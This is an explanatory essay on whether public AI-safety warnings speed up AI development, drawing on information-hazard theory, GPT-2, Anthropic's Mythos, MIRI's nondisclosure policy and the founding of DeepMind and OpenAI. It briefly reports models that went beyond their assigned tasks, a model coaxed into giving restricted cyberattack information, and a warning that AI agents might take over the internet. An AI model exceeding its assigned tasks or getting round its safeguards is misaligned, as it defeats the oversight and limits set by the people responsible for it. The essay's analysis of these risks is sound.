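# Whether publicity about AI safety speeds up AI development by others

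## The argument and where it came from

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some people who work on it believe future systems could escape human control and even kill everyone. For more than twenty years they have warned the public of this in essays, books, open letters and interviews, and company executives and government officials have since joined them. Safety publicity means any public statement by any of these people that AI is or may become dangerous.

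Warning people that AI could overpower humanity also means telling them that AI could be enormously powerful, and perhaps that someone could build it soon. Critics argue that some listeners responded to this second message by founding companies, investing money or pushing for government programmes sooner than they otherwise would have. If the critics are right, the publicity has caused acceleration, meaning that AI capabilities arrive earlier than they would have without it. Most of the warnings in dispute concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, or superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

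### From a warning to faster AI

The argument is that publishing a warning about AI can lead others to develop it sooner. Another actor, such as an entrepreneur, an investor or a defence ministry, hears the warning and comes to think AI is more feasible, more valuable or more likely to come from a rival. That actor then starts or expands a project, and capabilities arrive earlier as a result.

Hearing a warning matters only if the listener has the means to act and would not have picked up the same belief elsewhere. Films about superintelligent machines are decades old, so the idea itself is familiar, but a warning from a serious researcher can make it more credible to someone who is not already convinced. By the account of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, many people were unconvinced a decade ago. He told Bloomberg, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, that it was "impossible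 to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. A listener in 2026 can try the systems, so a new warning adds much less to what they know about feasibility, though it may still change what they expect from competitors.

Next, the listener has to pursue the technology for its power despite its danger. Someone who believed the whole warning might well stay away from the field. Those who go ahead either doubt the danger or accept it but think the technology would be safer in their own hands than in someone else's. A project started for the second reason is a counter-project, meant to keep someone its founders trust less from building the technology first.

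Finally, the project has to add to what would have happened without it. If a new company hires researchers who would have done the same work at Google, on the same chips, it has little effect on the pace of AI development. It speeds up development if it brings in new money or people, or if it sets off a race dynamic, in which each developer goes faster or takes less care because it expects the others to do the same.

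All of these links have to hold, so modest doubts about each one make the whole chain much less likely. If each of the four links after publication has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That is the chance for a single listener, but a warning has many. If each of a hundred able and wealthy listeners has only a 1% chance of starting a project, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it settles little to point out that nearly everyone who read the warnings started no project.

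### Danger, rivals and achievements

People on both sides of this debate tend to use the word "warnings" for quite different claims. Saying "this is dangerous" raises the listener's estimate of what the technology could do, without indicating who has it. Saying "a rival is building this" gives listeners a reason to hurry, even if they fully accept the danger. Saying "this has been achieved" removes doubt about whether the technology can work.

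A single announcement can serve several of these functions. In early September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and, in the same statement, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), raised unresolved safety questions about AI that helps build its own successors. A competitor could read that as a warning or as a progress report. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), written for the Associated Press, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that some of their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks. Those disclosures were also evidence of both capability and danger.

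The difference matters most when people cite precedents. Evidence that a government began a weapons programme on hearing that an enemy had one shows that alarm about a rival can prompt development, but it doesn't show that a philosopher's book about the dangers of a technology has the same effect.

### Publicity and research

A related complaint is about safety researchers' work rather than their public statements. In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI researcher describes how people who joined AI companies for the sake of safety ended up improving the products. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters,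 the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. The former researcher disagrees.

The blogger henryaj makes the same charge in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* and adds the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers make them larger. Once companies could predict the improvement, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run became much less risky.

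Both complaints may be fair, but they are about research rather than publicity. RLHF would make a chatbot just as useful if its inventors had never mentioned danger in public, so its success isn't evidence about publicity. Research and publicity do overlap somewhat. Public warnings drew some of these researchers into the field, and the former OpenAI researcher believes the scaling-laws paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible, which is an effect that announcing an achievement can also have.

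### Information hazards

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorted these hazards by what passes from one person to another.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea of using fission to make a bomb, for example, may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others repeat it. An attention hazard arises when someone increases the risk by drawing attention to an idea that is already known.

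In AI, the full recipe for training a leading model would be a data hazard, and the early suggestion that very large neural networks might become generally intelligent would have been an idea hazard. Most safety publicity contains neither, and if it speeds anything up, it does so by directing attention. In Bostrom's account, a person who wants to do damage has countless options and doesn't know which is best, so public discussion of the worst threats narrows the search. If a country's defence planners talk mainly about viruses, its enemies learn that viruses are worth looking into. The founder of an AI company usually doesn't mean anyone harm, but an ambitious person with money also has to choose what to work on, and an argument that AI will decide the future of humanity points them strongly toward AI. Bostrom also allows for harm without malice, since his category of competitiveness hazards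 includes cases where a rival merely learns something useful.

He did not think silence was the obvious remedy. He wrote that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because outsiders infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He granted that thinking about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) might do more harm than good, but added that one likes to believe the opposite.

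Bostrom's typology has limits for this question. It catalogues hazards but expressly leaves aside how common or serious they are. It also covers only true information, so it excludes cases where investors fund AI development because they believe a warning that exaggerates how close AGI is.

### How the charge took shape

The early worry was about governments. In a 2010 paper on machines that improve themselves, the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the military would try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. The participants started from the danger and brought up a foreign rival themselves, without needing to be told that one was at work.

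Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, quoted that passage in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). A friend had suggested to him that publicizing the idea of AI arms races might be unwise, because governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time to prepare. Tomasik thought the objection deserved respect and mentioned the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each release something on their own, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for all of them. He wrote that if open discussion proved too dangerous, one could promote international cooperation on other grounds without mentioning AI arms races.

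Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking was "not too risky". He argued that the idea was already in popular films and couldn't be contained, that governments can't design inspections or restrictions for a technology they know nothing about, and that a government that hears about the problem decades ahead has time to negotiate and less reason to panic. The last reason is weaker now. It assumed a long lead time, and Tomasik also relied on most AI research being public at the time, which meant that a country lost little by waiting. Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was holding back a model more powerful than its flagship, Astra.

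Others had the same thought at about that time. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 why they expected their awareness campaign to help, given that it might inspire people to build the technology it warned about. He says both knew the objection and agreed that it was entirely plausible. This is one critic's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier. But he also admits that he and others had wrongly expected a contest with foreign state projects rather than commercial competition between American companies.

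AI companies became central to the argument in 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that people worried about AI safety had started the best ones (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) for safety reasons. He was trying to explain why the safety movement didn't treat these companies the way environmentalists treat oil firms, but readers could easily take the same history as a criticism of the movement.

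On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to TIME (2023), Yudkowsky had spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could, and likely would, kill all of humanity. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), a newsletter item, reproduces the full post. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes the phrase about the decision to start OpenAI and adds that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

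The post is the most quotable evidence in the debate, but it needs careful handling. Altman can testify about why he co-founded OpenAI, but he was an outsider to DeepMind. He was also writing about Yudkowsky, who blamed people like him for endangering the world, and telling such a critic that he brought this about himself is a sharp retort. Smoking Robot took the post as part of a public quarrel. An introduction to an investor is a private favour, not publicity. Altman also did not say what he and his co-founders would have done if they had never read Yudkowsky, and the charge of acceleration depends on that.

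The post's timing also limits what it can show. Yudkowsky turned to mass publicity only afterwards, with a podcast later that month and then an article calling for a total halt to AI development, which came up at a White House press briefing. Any help he had given OpenAI by the time of the post came through writing for a small and unusually receptive readership, quite different from the voters and legislators whom public warnings reach.

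The charge soon spread to the general press. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused those who warn of extinction of doing their best to bring the technology about. Landau-Taylor gave the fullest version the following January. He predicted that if the US government becomes convinced of AI's importance, it will fund and organise the research for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies. As evidence for the charge, he cites entrepreneurs persuaded by the arguments, a $30 million grant to OpenAI and a recruiting pipeline into the companies, but only the first involves publicity.

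In 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, long a sceptic about imminent AGI, argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but "only accelerated it". He thinks their forecasts were wrong but influential, so he blames hype more than dangerous truths.

By then many of the loudest warnings came from the companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry needed to slow its work, and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, Veiga reported. Governments already had the idea of pursuing AI, so the open question was whether such warnings would make them hurry. Four days earlier the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had responded to the general call for a pause: "You can't, because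 the Chinese won't pause." This is the West Point reasoning, now from a cabinet member. His words show a refusal to slow down, which is weaker than a decision to speed up.

### The case for giving the warning

Defenders of publicity first argue that somebody would have built these systems anyway, because computers were getting faster, large technology companies had money to spend, and the potential rewards were obvious to anyone who thought about it. henryaj, who leans the other way, concedes that this may be true but doubts that anyone else was eager to spend millions of dollars training language models at the time. That doubt is reasonable for the early years but harder to sustain over a longer period, because if others were bound to follow, a project that starts early may bring a result forward by only a year or two.

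Acceleration may also be worth accepting. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048, using dates he admitted he had made up. If warnings put more cautious people in the lead, the world might be safer even if superintelligence arrived sooner. Alexander also credited the leading companies with safety teams that do good work and get access to the newest models. Without the warnings, the field might have had neither those teams nor that access.

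In another defence, the forum user evalu argues that AI safety would have become a cause even without its early advocates, but would have drawn passionate people into catchy but unproductive directions. One objection is that most subcultures think themselves unusually virtuous, so the claim should be discounted somewhat. The answer given to this is that groups with an explicit purpose usually do advance it. Neither side offers more than impressions, but the underlying point is sound, because if careful advocates had stayed quiet, others might have raised the issue carelessly.

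Warnings can also lead directly to restrictions, since legislatures don't restrict a technology, and governments don't sign treaties about it, unless someone has explained the danger. Alexander cites the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as rules that effectively stopped an industry. Such restrictions are slow because they require a majority or an international agreement, whereas a founder needs only a few colleagues and a backer. Any acceleration would therefore probably show up first, even if the restrictions eventually outweighed it. That is a reason not to judge the warnings only by the companies that have appeared so far, although later restrictions would be little help if dangerous systems had already been built.

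The American nuclear case is also partial evidence against Landau-Taylor's prediction that Washington, once persuaded, will always build. The United States restricted its civilian reactors but kept making warheads, so much depends on whether officials who hear the warnings come to see AI as an industry or as a weapon.

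## How a warning tells others what is possible

Different listeners act on different parts of a warning. Suppose a respected researcher announces that a new kind of AI could soon help criminals break into any bank. If a bank believes the warning, it repairs its software, while an intelligence agency may want the system for itself. How much the warning changes their behaviour depends partly on what they already believed.

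### How far a warning moves a sceptic

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take an investor who thinks a technology has a 5% chance of working within ten years. A researcher who knows the field well then warns the public that it is dangerous. The investor reckons that such a researcher would give this warning 60% of the time if the technology were going to work, and 10% of the time if it were not, since experts sometimes take fright at dead ends. The theorem multiplies the investor's earlier odds by the ratio of those two figures:

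(5/95) × (0.60/0.10) = 6/19

Odds of 6 to 19 are a probability of 6/25, or 24%. The investor still expects the technology to fail, but now thinks success is almost five times as likely as before.

That can change an investor's decision. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would return $100 million if it worked. At a 5% chance of success, the expected return is $5 million, so the investor doesn't fund it. At 24%, the expected return is $24 million, so the investor does.

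Learning of the danger can also discourage investment. Suppose the investor also concludes from the warning that the technology, if it works, has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster would cost the investor $500 million, the expected return drops to zero and the investor drops the project. If most of the damage would fall on other people and the investor's own share is only $50 million, the expected return is still $21.6 million. The warning can therefore still attract investors who would bear little of the harm themselves.

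All these figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to how informative the investor thinks the researcher is. If the researcher would have given the warning 40% of the time even about a dead end, out of habitual pessimism or because alarm is good marketing, the investor's estimate rises only to about 7%, which is too low to justify the project. Someone who already gave the technology a 90% chance moves to about 98%, which will change few plans. A second expert who reached the same view independently would raise the investor's estimate from 24% to about 65%, but one who repeats the first would add almost nothing.

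A warning should reveal most about what is feasible when it comes early, from someone who knows things the audience doesn't. Bostrom noted that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots. A sceptic therefore has more reason to listen when a serious academic does take up such a subject.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The clearest documented attention hazard came to light after a journalist bought two computers stolen from al-Qaeda. Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal paid $1,100 for them to replace his laptop, which had been smashed while he was covering the war in Afghanistan (ArtsJournal, 2004). They had been stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one.

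On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book on biological and chemical weapons. Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, quote him as writing that, although the weapons were dangerous, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. Al-Qaeda started a programme the next month, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000.

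This is better evidence than Altman's post about Yudkowsky, because al-Zawahiri was explaining his interest privately to a colleague, with no critic to provoke or audience to impress. There is slight doubt that he wrote the memo, since Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, which summarised the Journal's report, called it "apparently" his. The information was already in books, and the repeated expressions of concern gave him a reason to read them.

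It is less certain which expressions he had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he meant those of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how small an amount of a biological agent could devastate Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan as well.

George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, gave a rival explanation. He traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. That attack demonstrated what was possible, and no official could have kept it quiet. The structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s also included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The American warnings probably steered a search that was already under way, which is the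 effect Bostrom describes.

The warnings may also have been inaccurate. Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, argued that for a decade people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of bioterrorism (summarised in Carnegie Endowment, 2006). If he was right, al-Zawahiri may have picked up a mistaken idea of how easy the weapons were to make. Such exaggeration could waste an enemy's time, but it could also lead them to start a project that an accurate account would have discouraged.

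The memo is only partly comparable to the case of AI. The danger itself attracted al-Zawahiri, whereas an AI founder usually wants AI's power for other purposes. The closest parallel is a warning that criminals or hostile states could misuse an AI system. AI companies have twice given such warnings about models they had just built.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent English. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce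 the work, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

The next day, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who research language had reacted mostly negatively, with some saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

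Others caught up in the meantime. In May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced GROVER, a similar model, and at first withheld its larger versions too. In June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, wrote that he planned to publish a replication of GPT-2, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He explained in his *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might give someone a shortcut to a stronger model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

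Later that month two master's students at Brown University, neither with any experience in language modelling, published a full-size copy of GPT-2, which they had made by adapting GROVER's code. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing in *OpenGPT-2*. Google provided the computing.

Holding GPT-2 back slowed its spread compared with full release, even though it prompted the Brown group to try to copy the model. If OpenAI had released everything in February, nobody would have needed a copy, and the public would have had the full model six months sooner.

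The announcement probably sped others up compared with complete silence. But most of that effect would have come from the paper, which described the method and the results and would have been just as useful if it hadn't mentioned misuse. Even OpenAI couldn't tell how much difference the announcement had made, because, as Solaiman and colleagues write, the company had not known beforehand whether or how soon other laboratories would produce something similar.

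While monitoring public forums, the researchers did see people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and they thought media attention after the announcement was the reason. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants understood little about machine learning, and the researchers found no sign that they had the resources or plans to go further. This was a small-scale attention hazard, and it stopped at the point where people would have needed the means to act.

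In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. One reason it gave for releasing the full model was that people found its writing only slightly more credible than the August version's, scoring them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. Solaiman and colleagues also concluded that secrecy no longer offered protection, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller ones, and a motivated group could build the full model itself.

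The protection would not have lasted long anyway. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20. The post discusses an essay by Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Clark had come to think that people who forecast risks from AI are often right about what will happen but bad at predicting when, at what scale and how severely.

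### Claude Mythos

Anthropic made a similar decision about a far more capable system on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes the company's reason, that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers had not known about. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could repair their systems first.

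The announcement both gave a warning and reported an achievement. It gave competitors a target, though no code or model, and gave everyone outside the programme a reason to want access.

Many asked for access. South Korea's science ministry asked Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, and asked Anthropic to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Security Sovereignty Shaken by 'Mythos Shock'*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April that Anthropic was preparing to extend the programme to British banks. Anthropic later gave access to Japan. In Singapore, however, a minister told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access, and cautioned against assuming that it would always get new models early, ORF Middle East reported.

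It is harder to establish whether anyone began a rival effort because of the announcement. In late April, senior European government and industry cybersecurity officials said that Europe urgently needed its own hacking technology to rival Mythos (Gülen, 2026, *Europe urged to build rival AI after Anthropic's Mythos debut*), but their remarks do not show that a project had begun.

South Korea went further and is the best example. Its government said it would develop AI models specialised in security. Asia Business Daily's *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'* presents the announcement as a direct response to Anthropic's model. In July the science minister set out a plan to have such a model running by the end of the year.

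By then, however, South Korea had another motive. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, after Amazon's chief executive told officials that his researchers had got one of them to give out restricted information about cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls* reports that Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom had just joined Glasswing, and that the ministry had just secured access through a government agency. It describes the restrictions as a possible turning point for home-grown AI. ThreatCluster's *South Korea to Launch Sovereign Cybersecurity AI Amid US Export Controls* (2026) attributes the July plan to those controls. Anthropic's announcement seems to have created the demand for a domestic model, and losing access made it more urgent.

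In June the Chinese security company 360 unveiled Tulongfeng, a tool for finding vulnerabilities that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented as equivalent to Mythos. Quartz (2026) reported that he conceded Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic capability but said China couldn't wait for parity. According to The Decoder, he also called Mythos's abilities the "cyber-nuclear weapons of the AI era" and argued that both sides needed them for deterrence.

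Zhou plainly used the alarm over Mythos to promote this project, which looks like a response to Mythos, but 360 already had a working system. SecurityWeek reported that, in the weeks around Anthropic's announcement, the company was crediting its own AI system with about half of the vulnerabilities it had found at a Chinese hacking contest. Work on that system must have begun earlier, so Mythos can't have been the reason 360 started, though it may have brought the company more money or attention.

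Z.ai, another Chinese company, trained its GLM-5.3 model specifically to find vulnerabilities. In August the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison. It scored below both on a test of exploiting flaws. Z.ai also copied the cautious release, initially giving access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The timing is consistent with a response to Mythos, but Z.ai may instead have already been improving its models at coding and seen the same commercial opportunity.

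Anthropic's nearest competitor was another American company, OpenAI. By late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key tests. OpenAI hardly needed a warning to know that language models could find software flaws.

Bostrom had anticipated the general pattern, suggesting that a country with a large military lead might be able to keep only about one generation of weapons secret beyond what its rivals had. Introducing new generations faster would then push both sides forward without widening the gap. On that view, the countdown to others catching up began in April because Anthropic had decided to build Mythos, and the public warning affected only how soon they noticed.

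### Silence as a remedy

If warnings give the wrong people useful information, one answer is to say less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, tried a version of this. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone deliberately decided to publish them. MIRI worried that insights into making AI safe might also help others make it more powerful. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without asking at each step whether an idea was safe to share.

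Outsiders can learn from a silence if they notice it, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did when papers on nuclear fission disappeared from Western journals. A blanket rule has a clear advantage over case-by-case secrecy because, when an organisation withholds nearly everything, outsiders can learn very little from the absence of any particular paper.

The policy is a weak test, though, because nobody outside MIRI can compare what it withheld with what others later discovered. MIRI also said in 2020 that the research it had kept private had progressed less than it had hoped. And the policy covered technical results, not warnings. MIRI kept saying publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so anyone looking for a reason to take AGI seriously could still find one.

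A larger obstacle is that silence works only if everyone keeps it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in their 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse, which Tomasik had raised in connection with arms races. For example, eleven researchers might all hold the same finding, which would do more harm than good if published. If each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%.

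The paper's remedy is for people in this position to defer to the group, for example by voting. With the same eleven researchers, a majority would wrongly favour publication only about 0.03% of the time. That figure assumes their errors are independent, but researchers who read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes. In the case of GPT-2, Leahy talked to others and held back, while Gokaslan and Cohen judged that release would do more good, partly because a public model would help people detect machine-written text. Once they published, Leahy's restraint could no longer keep a full-size model out of circulation.

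The unilateralist's curse is a reason to consult others before giving a warning, but it doesn't settle whether warnings are harmful. A group that votes may decide to give the warning. If any member can block it, the person most worried about publicity decides for everyone, which creates the opposite error of withholding a warning worth giving.

Developers already know what they are building, so public silence about the danger mainly deprives everyone else of the chance to prepare or object. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, three members of OpenAI's policy staff discussed how poorly technologists and policymakers understood one another. One had found that simply explaining to officials where the technology might go over the next four or five years was very helpful, because they rarely heard a coherent technical account.

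After Anthropic disclosed Mythos, the European Central Bank asked banks to review their defences, Index.vn reported, and India's finance minister called an emergency meeting on 23 April and told banks to coordinate their response. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely secret, those institutions would have had less reason to hurry, while other developers would still have been working towards similar systems. Anthropic could have briefed some of them privately, but a company can brief only the organisations it thinks of, and Singapore's experience suggests that smaller countries may be briefed late.

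MIRI eventually moved towards publicity. By the start of 2024 it had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time, and had made persuading governments and the public its priority. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, who had announced the nondisclosure policy seven years earlier, published a book for general readers called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

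## How warnings led people to found AI companies

Yudkowsky's early readership was small, but it included several people who went on to found or fund AI companies. Critics regard these readers as the clearest case of warnings backfiring. Someone who believes that AGI is coming and that nobody can stop it founds a company to build it before less careful people do, which gives every other developer a new competitor. Anyone who comes to distrust the new company has the same reason to found another.

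People rarely start companies for only one reason, and founders tend to describe their motives favorably, so the best evidence is what they wrote to one another at the time. A lawsuit has made public a great deal of the correspondence between OpenAI's founders, but there is much less evidence about the other companies.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the explicit goal of creating AGI. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote *What just happened?*, describes Legg as an early member of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started, who had given talks warning about the risk. In 2011, Legg wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

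Legg's contact with Yudkowsky's circle went back further, to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001. Salon quotes the list's description of itself, which included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its topics. The Singularity is a hypothetical moment when AI begins to redesign itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. People who join a list like that hope for advanced AI at least as much as they fear it. If the circle strengthened Legg's interest, some of its influence came from enthusiasm rather than warnings.

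Yudkowsky also helped the founders find money. In 2006 he started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then followed Thiel to his mansion and asked him to invest in the company, and Thiel put in $1.85 million, by Salon's account. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the next year. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him that AGI could threaten humanity's survival.

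Tallinn's investment fits the critics' argument well, because he read public warnings about AI and then helped fund it. Thiel's fits less well, because he was already co-hosting a conference on AI's promise as well as its dangers, and the conference gave the founders a chance to meet him. Émile Torres, the philosopher and historian who wrote the Salon article, argues that without the conference DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". The weaker claim, that DeepMind would have been delayed, is easier to accept. Hassabis and Legg already meant to build AGI when they went looking for money, so they would probably have tried other investors if Thiel had refused. But few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, and the search could have been long.

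Hassabis seems to have been driven mainly by science. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that Hassabis had almost all the executive power by then and that Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently set up a safety team and a secretive AGI team, and both struggled to recruit because their members took AGI much more seriously than their colleagues did. So Legg, the founder most influenced by the warnings, was not directing most of the company's work.

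### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could attract many of the top fifty or so researchers. Musk replied within two hours that it was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, reproduces the exchange.

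Altman's email contains almost all the reasoning for a counter-project in a few lines. He didn't explain in it why anyone might want to stop AI, but he had written on his blog that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Public warnings probably contributed to that belief. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* notes that Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and had each met him at least once in 2015. Altman's plan also depended on his belief that nobody could stop the technology and on Google being ahead.

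In June he sent Musk a more detailed plan, and Musk replied "Agree on all". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and a board of five would decide how to use it for the good of the world. Field summarises this and many later messages from the court exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In November Musk explained why he was willing to take time away from Tesla and SpaceX. If he really believed that AI might be "the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He proposed calling the laboratory Freemind, to set it apart from DeepMind, which he thought wanted to keep the technology to itself.

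Rivalry affected OpenAI's fundraising plans from the start. Altman and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman meant to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk eventually gave the non-profit under $45 million, while its other donors together gave over $90 million. The $1 billion figure was about seven times what OpenAI collected as a charity. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the press release announcing OpenAI, in December 2015, was to attract the best researchers. Anyone at Google who read it would have learned that a well-funded competitor wanted to hire Google's staff.

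Musk later gave a more personal account, telling a jury in April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page, a co-founder of Google, had predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought he wasn't taking the risks seriously. By this account, the immediate cause was a private quarrel, though it arose because Musk was already worried about AI. One reader of the emails doubts that the quarrel mattered much, arguing that people like Musk want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than others. On that view, Musk would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead.

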